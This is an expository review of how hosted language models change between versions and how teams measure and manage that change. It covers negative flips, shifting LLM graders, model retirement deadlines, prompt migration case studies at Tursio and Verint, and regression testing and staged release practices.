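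Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the drift, so a team would need something like the altered-passage test before replacing part of a jointly trained system. Shuffling the retrieved documents is a weaker test. Song and colleagues showed that it hardly affected their trained generator, and they count this as robustness, but a generator that ignored its documents would also pass. Their generator does seem to use its documents on PopQA, where the original model answered only 22.8% of questions correctly without any. On TriviaQA, the original model answered 69.4% correctly without documents, so memorized knowledge could account for much more of the result.

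## Hosted language models that change between versions

Many companies use language models that run on a provider's servers. These companies receive only the model's text output, so they cannot use the training methods that reduce negative flips. They can pin a version, but only for a while. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that providers retire old models on a published schedule, which forces customers to move to a newer one.

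### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programming problems, output run exactly as received | 52% | 10% |
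| The same problems, with text other than code removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered by an agent that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prime-number result attracted the most attention. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote out its reasoning, in 638 characters on average, but the June version wrote about four characters, usually just "No". Without that instruction, the March version was right 59.6% of the time, so most of its lead over the June version came from writing out the steps.

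Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the first version of the study in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behavior, which providers often adjust with cheaper training afterward. The first version of the study had tested the models only on prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both models were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

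The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%, so the March version must have been doing more than guessing. The two results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The revised study drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of these have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently identify many of the composites with small factors when it wrote out its steps.

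The fall was therefore real, but the June version may have stopped writing out the steps without losing the ability to do the task. Neither test shows how well it would have done with a prompt that got it to write them out.

### Why a parser breaks either way

In the programming test, the June version put its code between rows of backquotes, which chat windows use to format code. Python can't run a file that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had checked only whether the output ran, not whether the code was correct. The revised figures support their objection, since GPT-4 solved more problems in June than in March once the extra text was removed.

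A program that sends the model's output straight to Python does not benefit from this improvement. It received working code 52% of the time in March and 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point and note that a change in behavior can affect users much like a loss of ability. The repair here is easy, because a few lines of code can strip out the backquotes, but someone first has to notice the problem and find its cause.

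Small formatting changes can also break downstream programs. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March, but only 0.5% of the time in June, when the new version capitalized the first letter. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program looking for an exact match would reject nearly every June answer.

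An update can also fix parsing failures. The Wikipedia agent's software expected each reply in a fixed format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but used the wrong format, so the software could not parse it. Fewer such failures may explain much of the rise in GPT-4's score from 1.2% to 37.8%. On the same task, GPT-3.5's score fell by almost 9 percentage points.

On the medical questions, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, with the upper limit reached if the other 4% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be chance. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, but 2.8% also changed when the researchers ran the March version twice, and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice.

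### Fifty runs of every question

Xu and Wu's August 2026 study compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench with instructions that a program can check. They ran each model 50 times on each item with the same settings to separate real changes from chance.

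An item counted as reliably changed if it passed Fisher's exact test and its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points. The test calculates how often chance alone would split the right answers between two versions at least as unevenly as observed. With hundreds of items, some will look changed by luck, so the researchers set the test's cutoff to keep the expected share of false alarms at 5%. A fall from 45 right answers out of 50 to 25 easily meets both conditions. A fall from 30 to 20 is large enough but fails the test, because chance produces a gap that large about 7% of the time.

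They then checked the whole procedure with a permutation test. For each item, they pooled the two models' 100 results and randomly split them into two groups of 50, as if the version made no difference. They repeated this 1,000 times for each comparison, and in at least 95% of the repetitions the procedure flagged no items.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
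|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

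Every comparison contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, doing reliably better on 34 of the 300 prompts and reliably worse on 25. A product that depended on prompts like those 25 would have gotten worse even though the average rose. Losses can also cluster by subject. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA as a whole but 3.2 points lower on its 57 medical questions.

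Updating more often can mean more disruption in total. On Omni-MATH, results changed reliably on 23 of the 100 problems in the first update and 24 in the second, but differed on only 15 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as the second update reversed some of the earlier changes. A team that skipped GPT-5.5 would have had fewer changes to deal with, but would have gone without its better math results in the meantime.

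These shares don't apply to every workload. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a widely used test, because only 2 of 30 sampled questions met this condition. They also queried the models one after another over two weeks, so a change in OpenAI's servers during that time would look like a difference between versions.

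Some evidence comes from tasks closer to ordinary work. Toloka, which sells AI testing, reports in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* that GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.5 on 711 business workflows in every matched configuration. Two of the GPT-5.6 models had beaten GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents.

### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench's checking program can score each answer in two ways. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as written. Loose scoring applies the same checks after cleaning up certain surface formatting.

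| IFBench score | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

The strict score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the loose score fell by only 0.04, so nearly all of the average decline came from formatting. Formatting also accounted for most of the earlier gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was 1.9 points under strict scoring and about 0.7 under loose scoring.

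Whether the strict or loose score matters depends on who or what uses the output. A person reading the answers would see almost no difference on average between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a strict parser would reject more of the newer model's output, much as Python rejected GPT-4's backquotes three years earlier. The loose scores are averages, and Xu and Wu report item-level changes only for strict scoring, so a loose score could have barely moved because gains on some items cancelled losses on others.

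### Why single runs mislead

Most counts of negative flips compare one answer per question from each version, so chance alone can produce flips, as it did between two copies of the same image classifier. If both versions answer a question correctly 50% of the time, a single comparison shows a negative flip 25% of the time, even though nothing has changed. A single comparison can also miss a real decline. If the success rate on a question falls from 90% to 50%, the comparison shows a negative flip only 45% of the time.

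Xu and Wu measured this by picking one of the 50 runs at random for each model and item. Across the nine comparisons, the single runs produced 175 negative flips, but only 87 were on items that had become reliably worse. The single runs also missed most of the 202 cases in which an item became reliably worse, showing no change in 105 and an apparent improvement in 10.

Setting a model to always choose its most likely next token, known as greedy decoding, removes most of the randomness, but single answers are still an unreliable way to compare versions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared versions of two small open models on 2,000 questions, with ten runs per question. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, single greedy answers missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable. A greedy answer depends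 only on which token is most likely at each step, not on how likely it is, so it can stay the same when the success rate changes a lot, or change when the success rate barely does.

Cacioli suggests that three runs per question are enough for good reliability. This may be true for comparing success rates across a whole benchmark, where a model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time. Three runs aren't enough to establish that performance on a particular question has changed. Even if the old version is right three times and the new one wrong three times, Fisher's test gives a 10% probability of a split that uneven by chance. A team with a few critical requests would do better to run those many times than to run a large benchmark once.

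### Predicting which answers will flip

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which requests would go wrong after a model update, so that a company could send those requests to the old model or to a person. They tested five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on multiple-choice questions, math and programming. In the five main updates, the share of the old model's correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest figure came from a math benchmark on which a Mistral update raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

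The simplest signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. Other signals compared the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model assigned to the new answer than the old model did, or how much the models' internal representations of the same text differed. The researchers scored each signal by its AUC for ranking flips as riskier than answers that stayed correct, where random guessing gives 0.5.

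Confidence predicted flips well on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. It was much less reliable for programming, perhaps because a model can confidently write code that fails a test. For one Gemma update its AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing, and adding a comparison of the two models' probabilities raised this to about 0.76, though both figures come from a dataset with only 17 flips. On harder math, comparisons between versions helped for three of the five updates. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

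One type of signal, which compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the answer options, had an AUC close to 1 on multiple-choice questions. If the old answer was right, any change of answer is a flip, so this comparison comes close to observing the flip itself. Sheng and Lu therefore reported it separately.

These scores also apply only when the team knows which old answers were right. Without this knowledge, the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, where returning to the old model wouldn't help.

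Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three of the tests. In one, selecting requests by confidence caught 40% of the flips. In the other two, comparing the versions worked better than using confidence and caught about 30%. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one test, by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems. The method also sends back some requests that only the new model would have answered correctly, and these losses can outweigh the gains.

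All this would be harder for a customer of a hosted model, because most of the signals require token probabilities or internal states that closed models don't expose, and the customer can't fall back to the old version once the provider retires it.

### When the model is the grader

All these comparisons require deciding whether an answer is right. For tasks that a program can't check, teams often use another language model as a grader. The grader consumes the system's output, and its scores affect which versions a team launches. If the grader changes, every score can change even when the graded systems stay the same.

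Suppose a team launches a system only if its average grade is at least 80. The current version scored 82, and the team's improved version would have scored 85 with the same grader. But the provider has since replaced the grader with one that marks everything 6 points lower, so the improved version scores 79. The team sees a 3-point drop and rejects the new version, even though it is better than the current one.

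In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab measured how language models' relevance grades change between versions. The models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. The study used human grades from 2019 and 2020 as the correct answers and tested six model families: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. The table shows results with the UMBRELA prompt, which leads the model through a few steps to a grade. An exact match is a grade identical to the human one.

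| Update | Exact matches, 2019 | Exact matches, 2020 | Correct grades lost, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 59.5% to 48.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |

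Yu and colleagues describe the last column as shares of the old model's correct grades, but the figures fit only as shares of all graded passages. GPT-4o Mini graded 56% to 60% of passages correctly, and 28% of those would be at most 17% of all passages. Accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points, so the correct grades lost with GPT-5 Mini must amount to at least 20% of all passages. If the figures are shares of all passages, GPT-5 Mini misgraded about half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

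The smallest loss, 2.3%, may include some noise. The researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times, and overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. Overall accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual grades changed between runs.

Newer models aren't reliably better graders in other tasks either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. No release was significantly more accurate than the one before it.

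### The grading prompt and the cost of going back

The same update can have very different effects depending on the prompt. Yu and colleagues also tested EXAM, a prompt that splits grading into steps. A model first writes questions that a relevant passage should answer. The grader then rates how well the passage answers each one, and these ratings determine the grade. They kept the questions fixed within each family, so only the grader changed.

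With EXAM, the update to GPT-5 Mini lost 11.5% of grades instead of 28.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. In the update from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash, EXAM lost more grades than UMBRELA, 11.5% against 4.8%. The researchers suggest that EXAM's many steps give a small change more chances to alter the final grade, while its explicit questions limit the damage when an update badly disrupts the model. This explanation is plausible but untested. With EXAM, Qwen's accuracy on the 2019 data still fell from 47.9% to 15.2% in the update from 2.5 to 3.

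To find out why grades got worse, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the older and newer Gemini Flash models' explanations. With UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis (31% of cases) was that the newer model put too much weight on one detail. With EXAM, 18% of the grades that got worse contradicted the model's own sound reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of the nearly 12,000 diagnoses themselves, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study.

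Providers often cut the price of older models, so a team may be tempted to go back to one. Going from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 loses correct grades on 21.8% of passages, compared with 6.7% in the upgrade. As with the image classifiers, the difference between the two figures must equal the change in accuracy. It is 15.1 points, which falls between the accuracy gains of 12.9 and 16.9 points in the two years. Yu and colleagues warn against using older models to save money, but going back can also recover more correct grades than it loses. With UMBRELA, going back from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-4o Mini would lose correct grades on only about 7% of passages and recover the 28% lost in the upgrade.

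Editing the grading prompt can also change the scores, even when the model stays the same. In a small test described in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the same eight saved outputs averaged 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 under three versions of the prompt.

### Whether rankings survive a new grader

A team choosing between two search systems needs to know which is better, and a new grader can get many individual grades wrong without changing that ranking. Lowering both systems' scores equally leaves the ranking the same, and random errors tend to average out over many queries. The ranking is at risk when the errors affect the systems differently, for example when the grader penalizes a style of answer that only one of them uses.

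Yu and colleagues don't report rankings of search systems, so their study can't show whether those updates changed the rankings. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a study of personalized AI assistants, regraded 11 models after replacing GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader. The scores changed, but the main ranking stayed much the same. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work in which relevance grades made by models ranked search systems much as reference grades did. Agreement was lower on individual topics, where there are fewer grades to average.

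*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found less agreement among four graders, one from Google and three from Anthropic. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, tau was between 0.87 and 0.96. On Arena-Hard it fell as low as 0.42, meaning two graders disagreed about the order of 29% of model pairs. Most of these comparisons are between different models rather than successive versions of the same model, and some of the graded answers were cut short, which may have affected the result.

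Model rankings are least reliable when a team mixes scores from two versions of a grader. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined Perspective, a hosted service that scores text for toxicity. After updates to the service, the same saved outputs received lower scores. A new language model could therefore look less toxic than an older one just because researchers scored it later.

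### Recalibrating, regrading or keeping the old grader

Ranking single items is harder than ranking systems because each item may have only one grade. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade several hundred machine learning research proposals. They measured how far the average grade shifted, in standard deviations. They also checked how much the top 30% of proposals changed, since a team might fund or develop only those. Two runs of the same version can also disagree, so the last column shows how much more the top 30% changed between versions than between runs of the same version.

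| Update | Shift in average grade | Kendall's tau | Share of the top 30% replaced | Excess over repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

About two-thirds of Qwen's turnover would have occurred without an update, so a single grade was already an unreliable way to choose proposals. Nearly all of Gemma's turnover came from the update. The new version graded weak proposals much more strictly and strong ones more leniently, and these changes largely canceled out, so the average barely moved.

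The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so someone reading the explanations might not have suspected a problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variety in the scores. The model could still tell good code from bad when grading, so a test on one kind of material wouldn't have been enough to approve or reject it for another.

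Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader on a small, fixed set of examples before using it, which takes about 200 calls. If the new grader gives most examples the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If only the general level of the scores has changed, the team can convert them. If the order has changed, the team should regrade everything or keep the old grader. No conversion based on the old score alone can correct the order, because two proposals with the same old score may deserve different new ones.

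The researchers set the exact thresholds for these rules after seeing most of their data, then tried them on the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test indicated that the new grader was stricter but still separated good proposals from bad, and the recommendation was to convert the scores. Before conversion, 33% of a larger set of proposals passed with one version and failed with the other. Conversion reduced this to 19%.

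## Moving company applications to a new language model

A team can keep using an old grader, or any other hosted model, only until the provider shuts it down. Before then, the team has to choose a replacement, adapt its prompts and check that the application still works.

### Deadlines and how developers meet them

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. In its schedule as of November 2026, GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, six months after OpenAI announced the retirement. GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, 2027, three months after the announcement, and OpenAI gives no reason in the schedule for the shorter notice. OpenAI also planned to close its evaluation service on November 30, 2026, so teams that kept their tests there had to move them too.

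Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retires models to free capacity for new ones, and has historically deprecated most models about a year after release.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models. An estimated 82% of these migrations came after the model's shutdown date. Only 40% of the late migrations checked by hand were repairs to a live product, so not all of them followed a failure. Some failures were easy to miss. One dog-breed identification program kept running after its model disappeared, but it always answered "Golden Retriever".

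Most developers only replaced the model's name. About 8% of the changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Public code includes many small projects, so companies may be more careful.

### Rewriting prompts at Tursio

Tursio makes a search tool that turns everyday questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the tool on GPT-4-32k and tuned the prompts until every test passed. OpenAI then gave a year's notice that it would retire the model. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI soon gave three months' notice that it would shut that model down, and Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1.

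| Model | Prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Old | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | Old | 98% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Old | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | New | 100% |

The failure rates were therefore 2% and 2.7%, but the paper doesn't give the number of tests. The old model passed all of them, so every failure was a negative flip, and the suite could not record an improvement.

These rates may be more serious than they look, because each user question triggers an average of 33 calls to a language model. If each call had an independent 2% chance of failing, about 49% of questions would have at least one failed call ($1 - 0.98^{33}$). This is only an illustration, because Tripathi and colleagues don't say whether a test covers one call or a whole question, and some failed calls might not affect the answer.

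Both new models sometimes invented column names or misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor. When asked for a trend "over time", it left out the command to sort the results because the request didn't mention sorting. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which the downstream software couldn't parse.

The old prompt for extracting filters, the conditions that select rows from a database, had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format, including what to return when there are no filters, and instructs the model to infer columns that the question only implies. Prompts that had been a few lines long grew to about a page.

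The team also built a set of 110 questions from hundreds of customers' workloads, including hard ones with implied conditions, such as "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months". For each new model, the team runs these questions, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats until all the questions pass. It then runs the older regression tests. If any fail, it adds questions to the set and starts again.

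Tripathi and colleagues report that the first migration took a couple of months and that this procedure cuts the time to a couple of weeks. The saving is plausible, but it is one company's estimate, and some of it may come from the team's growing experience. Their claim that the new prompts fully restored reliability is harder to accept, because the team rewrote the prompts until the tests passed. Even if a model answered 110 fresh questions without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), the rate that caused concern with GPT-4.5-preview.

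### Choosing a replacement at Verint

Verint has over a dozen products that use language models, and those models are retired roughly every 12 months. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions from supplied documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month.

Eleven models passed the company's checks on matters such as cost, privacy and licensing. The team first rejected two that couldn't reliably produce the XML format its software expects. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding correctly formatted examples to the prompt fixed it. A strict test with the old prompt would have eliminated Qwen3-32B, which later became the main replacement.

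The team then compared the remaining models with Claude 3 Haiku on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test, and on a smaller internal set. It counted "I don't know" separately because it prefers that answer to a wrong one. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, graded the answers against the source documents, and three people graded a sample to check how reliable its grades were. On the internal questions, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 37 of the 40 answers that people considered right, but also 5 of the 14 they considered wrong.

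Such small counts leave the grader's error rates uncertain. The team therefore drew many plausible values for these rates and recalculated the difference between two models each time, which gave a range for the difference instead of a single number. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that the grader accepts and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If right and wrong answers are equally common to begin with, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

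$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With the average estimates for the internal questions, $a = 0.905$ and $b = 0.375$, an accepted answer has a 71% chance of being right, and a rejected answer has a 13% chance. If the grader accepts 10 more answers out of 100 from one model than from another, the method therefore gives that model about 6 more right answers.

This method probably underestimates the differences. With these error rates, a true lead of 10 points would appear as a lead of about 5 in the grader's scores, and the method would shrink it again to about 3 because it starts by assuming that both models are right half the time. The direction of the estimated difference stays the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the estimated sizes of the differences.

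Qwen3-32B outscored Claude 3 Haiku by an estimated 9.8 points on the internal questions (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2) and 6.4 points on HotpotQA. Gemma 3's estimated lead on the internal questions was 0.6 points, with an interval from −4.8 to 6.0. The team rejected Gemma 3 because they couldn't be confident it was an improvement, although it may have been just as good as the old model. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that, because their test sets were small, they may have ruled out some models unnecessarily.

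They chose Qwen3-32B for most uses and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for those that involve processing files. Both were more accurate on average than Claude 3 Haiku and responded faster. The comparison doesn't show how many questions only the old model answered correctly.

The team also tried five new prompts for Nova 2 Lite. It used MIPROv2, a program that automatically searches for better prompts, for two of them. The table shows the estimated change in the share of correct answers compared with the old prompt, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

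| New prompt | Internal questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| The same, plus a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |
| Amazon's prompt optimizer | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| MIPROv2, tuned for word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| MIPROv2, tuned for the grader's verdicts | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |

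None of the prompts was clearly better on both sets. The MIPROv2 prompts helped on the internal questions but made the model answer "I don't know" more often on both sets. Capital letters looked mildly promising, and the team did not rule out testing them further.

Verint's old prompt transferred well, but Tursio's did not. One likely reason is that Verint's prompt already gave specific formatting rules, while Tursio's relied on the model to infer what the company wanted. Tursio also needed every test to pass, so a 2% loss broke its release process, whereas Verint's averages could hide a loss of that size on particular questions.

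### Judging a new model by an old prompt

We can write $Q(m, p)$ for the quality of an application with model $m$ and prompt $p$. If a team changes the model to $m'$ and the prompt to $p'$, the total gain is

$$\underbrace{Q(m', p) - Q(m, p)}_{\text{new model, old prompt}} + \underbrace{Q(m', p') - Q(m', p)}_{\text{rewriting the prompt}}$$

A team that tests only with the old prompt measures the first part and misses the second.

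Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the improvement from a newer image generator came from the model and how much from changes in users' prompts in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model produced closer matches. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 gave only 51% of that improvement. The rest came from the way people wrote for the newer model, with prompts that were 24% longer on average. Those longer prompts brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2.

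A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, which reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture. The 2023 experiment covered only one update of an image model, so the even split of the gain between model and prompt may not hold for a business application. It does show that old prompts can make a new model look much less useful than it is.

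Rewriting prompts has its own risks. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimized for one model on another. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. A similar test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), in which models judged whether one statement follows from another, found an average loss of 1.4%. The new prompts also changed nearly 10% of the answers. A team that rewrites a prompt to fix a few failures therefore has to repeat the tests that had already passed.

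The amount of testing grows quickly, since five candidate models with four prompts each need 20 rounds. Verint kept the work manageable by choosing its models first, mostly with the old prompt, and then trying other prompts. However, a team that works in this order may discard a model that would have performed best with a different prompt.

### When a prompting technique stops helping

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested how well common prompting techniques carry over to newer models in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. They asked six models to write 218 Python functions, using five kinds of prompt and three runs each, for a total of 19,620 generations. They then removed tasks with unusable output, which left 195 functions. The table shows how many of these passed their tests, averaged over the three runs.

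| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 81.7 | 82.7 | 72.0 | 72.7 |
| Two examples | 90.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 74.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80.7 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Steps, with right and wrong examples | 88.3 | 90.3 | 68.3 | 77.3 |
| Steps written as code | 75.7 | 80.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that structured prompts help newer GPT models less or even hurt them, while Qwen models continue to benefit. Adding two examples gained about eight functions with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only two with GPT-4o. However, asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly hurt both models, and the prompt with right and wrong examples helped GPT-4o a little more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some techniques helped Qwen2.5, but Qwen2 had gained almost nothing from any of them, so the benefit was new rather than continuing.

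Whether an update was an improvement could depend on the prompt. A team using the two-example prompt would have gone from 90 functions to 85 by moving to GPT-4o, while a team that gave only the task would have gained one function. The first team could have recovered its loss by switching to the prompt with right and wrong examples.

The differences amount to only a few functions, and Rudyk and colleagues report no significance tests. Their three runs were very similar, so they add little independent evidence. A third comparison, of Mistral models, pairs a small model with one more than 17 times its size, so it is hard to separate the effect of a newer version from the effect of scale. All six models are old by late 2026, so the study can't show which techniques work on current models. It is best read as a reason to retest a technique after an update.

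### Regression tests for an application

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) was an early case for regression testing of hosted language models. In ordinary software, one failed regression test points to a bug, but a language model changes some of its answers with every update. Ma, Yang and Kästner therefore propose grouping similar inputs and setting a pass mark for each group.

Their own experiment shows why the groups matter. They had five GPT-3.5 models classify online comments as toxic or harmless. On GitHub discussions, 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong were about toxic discussions, which made up less than half of the data.

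They also recommend recording the prompt version along with the model version. Between March and June 2023, one update lowered the accuracy of their simplest prompt on general comments from 76.7% to 67.1%, but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. These figures mainly reflect how often the models wrongly flagged harmless comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a model that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

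In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) turn this advice into a release rule. A team writes down what the application must do, groups its tests by risk, and blocks an update if any group misses its threshold. For a coding assistant, they suggest a 95% pass rate on database code, perfect formatting of structured output and no security violations.

Thresholds like these are hard to set because the same model can pass a test once and fail it the next time. Suppose a model formats 99% of its answers correctly. Its chance of passing 100 formatting tests in a row is only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so requiring a perfect score would usually block a new model even if it were as reliable as the one in use. A looser threshold could miss a real decline. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and list how to set them as an open problem. Ma and colleagues call for statistical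 tests that allow for random variation.

Some evidence suggests that organized testing finds more problems. In *RETAIN*, Dixit, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave people a tool that compares the outputs of two models and describes the differences. Users found twice as many errors as they did with manual evaluation. Chishti and colleagues tested their approach by hand with 25 prompts on several Claude models and found that structured output changed more between versions than database and login code did. Neither result shows how many failures such tests prevent once an application is in use.

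### Staged release and rollback

Tests can't cover everything users will ask, so teams often introduce a new model gradually. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual stages. In a shadow deployment, the new model processes real requests, but users still get the old model's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new model's answers. An A/B test then compares the two versions' effects on the business. The conversational assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) went through similar stages, and its engineers expanded the release by region and language while keeping the previous system available.

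*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. The size of the drop this can detect depends on the amount of traffic. At Verint's volume, 5% of traffic over two days is about 18,000 chats, enough to detect a one-point drop from a 90% success rate. A service with 1,000 requests a day would get only 100 results, and chance could easily move the success rate by several points.

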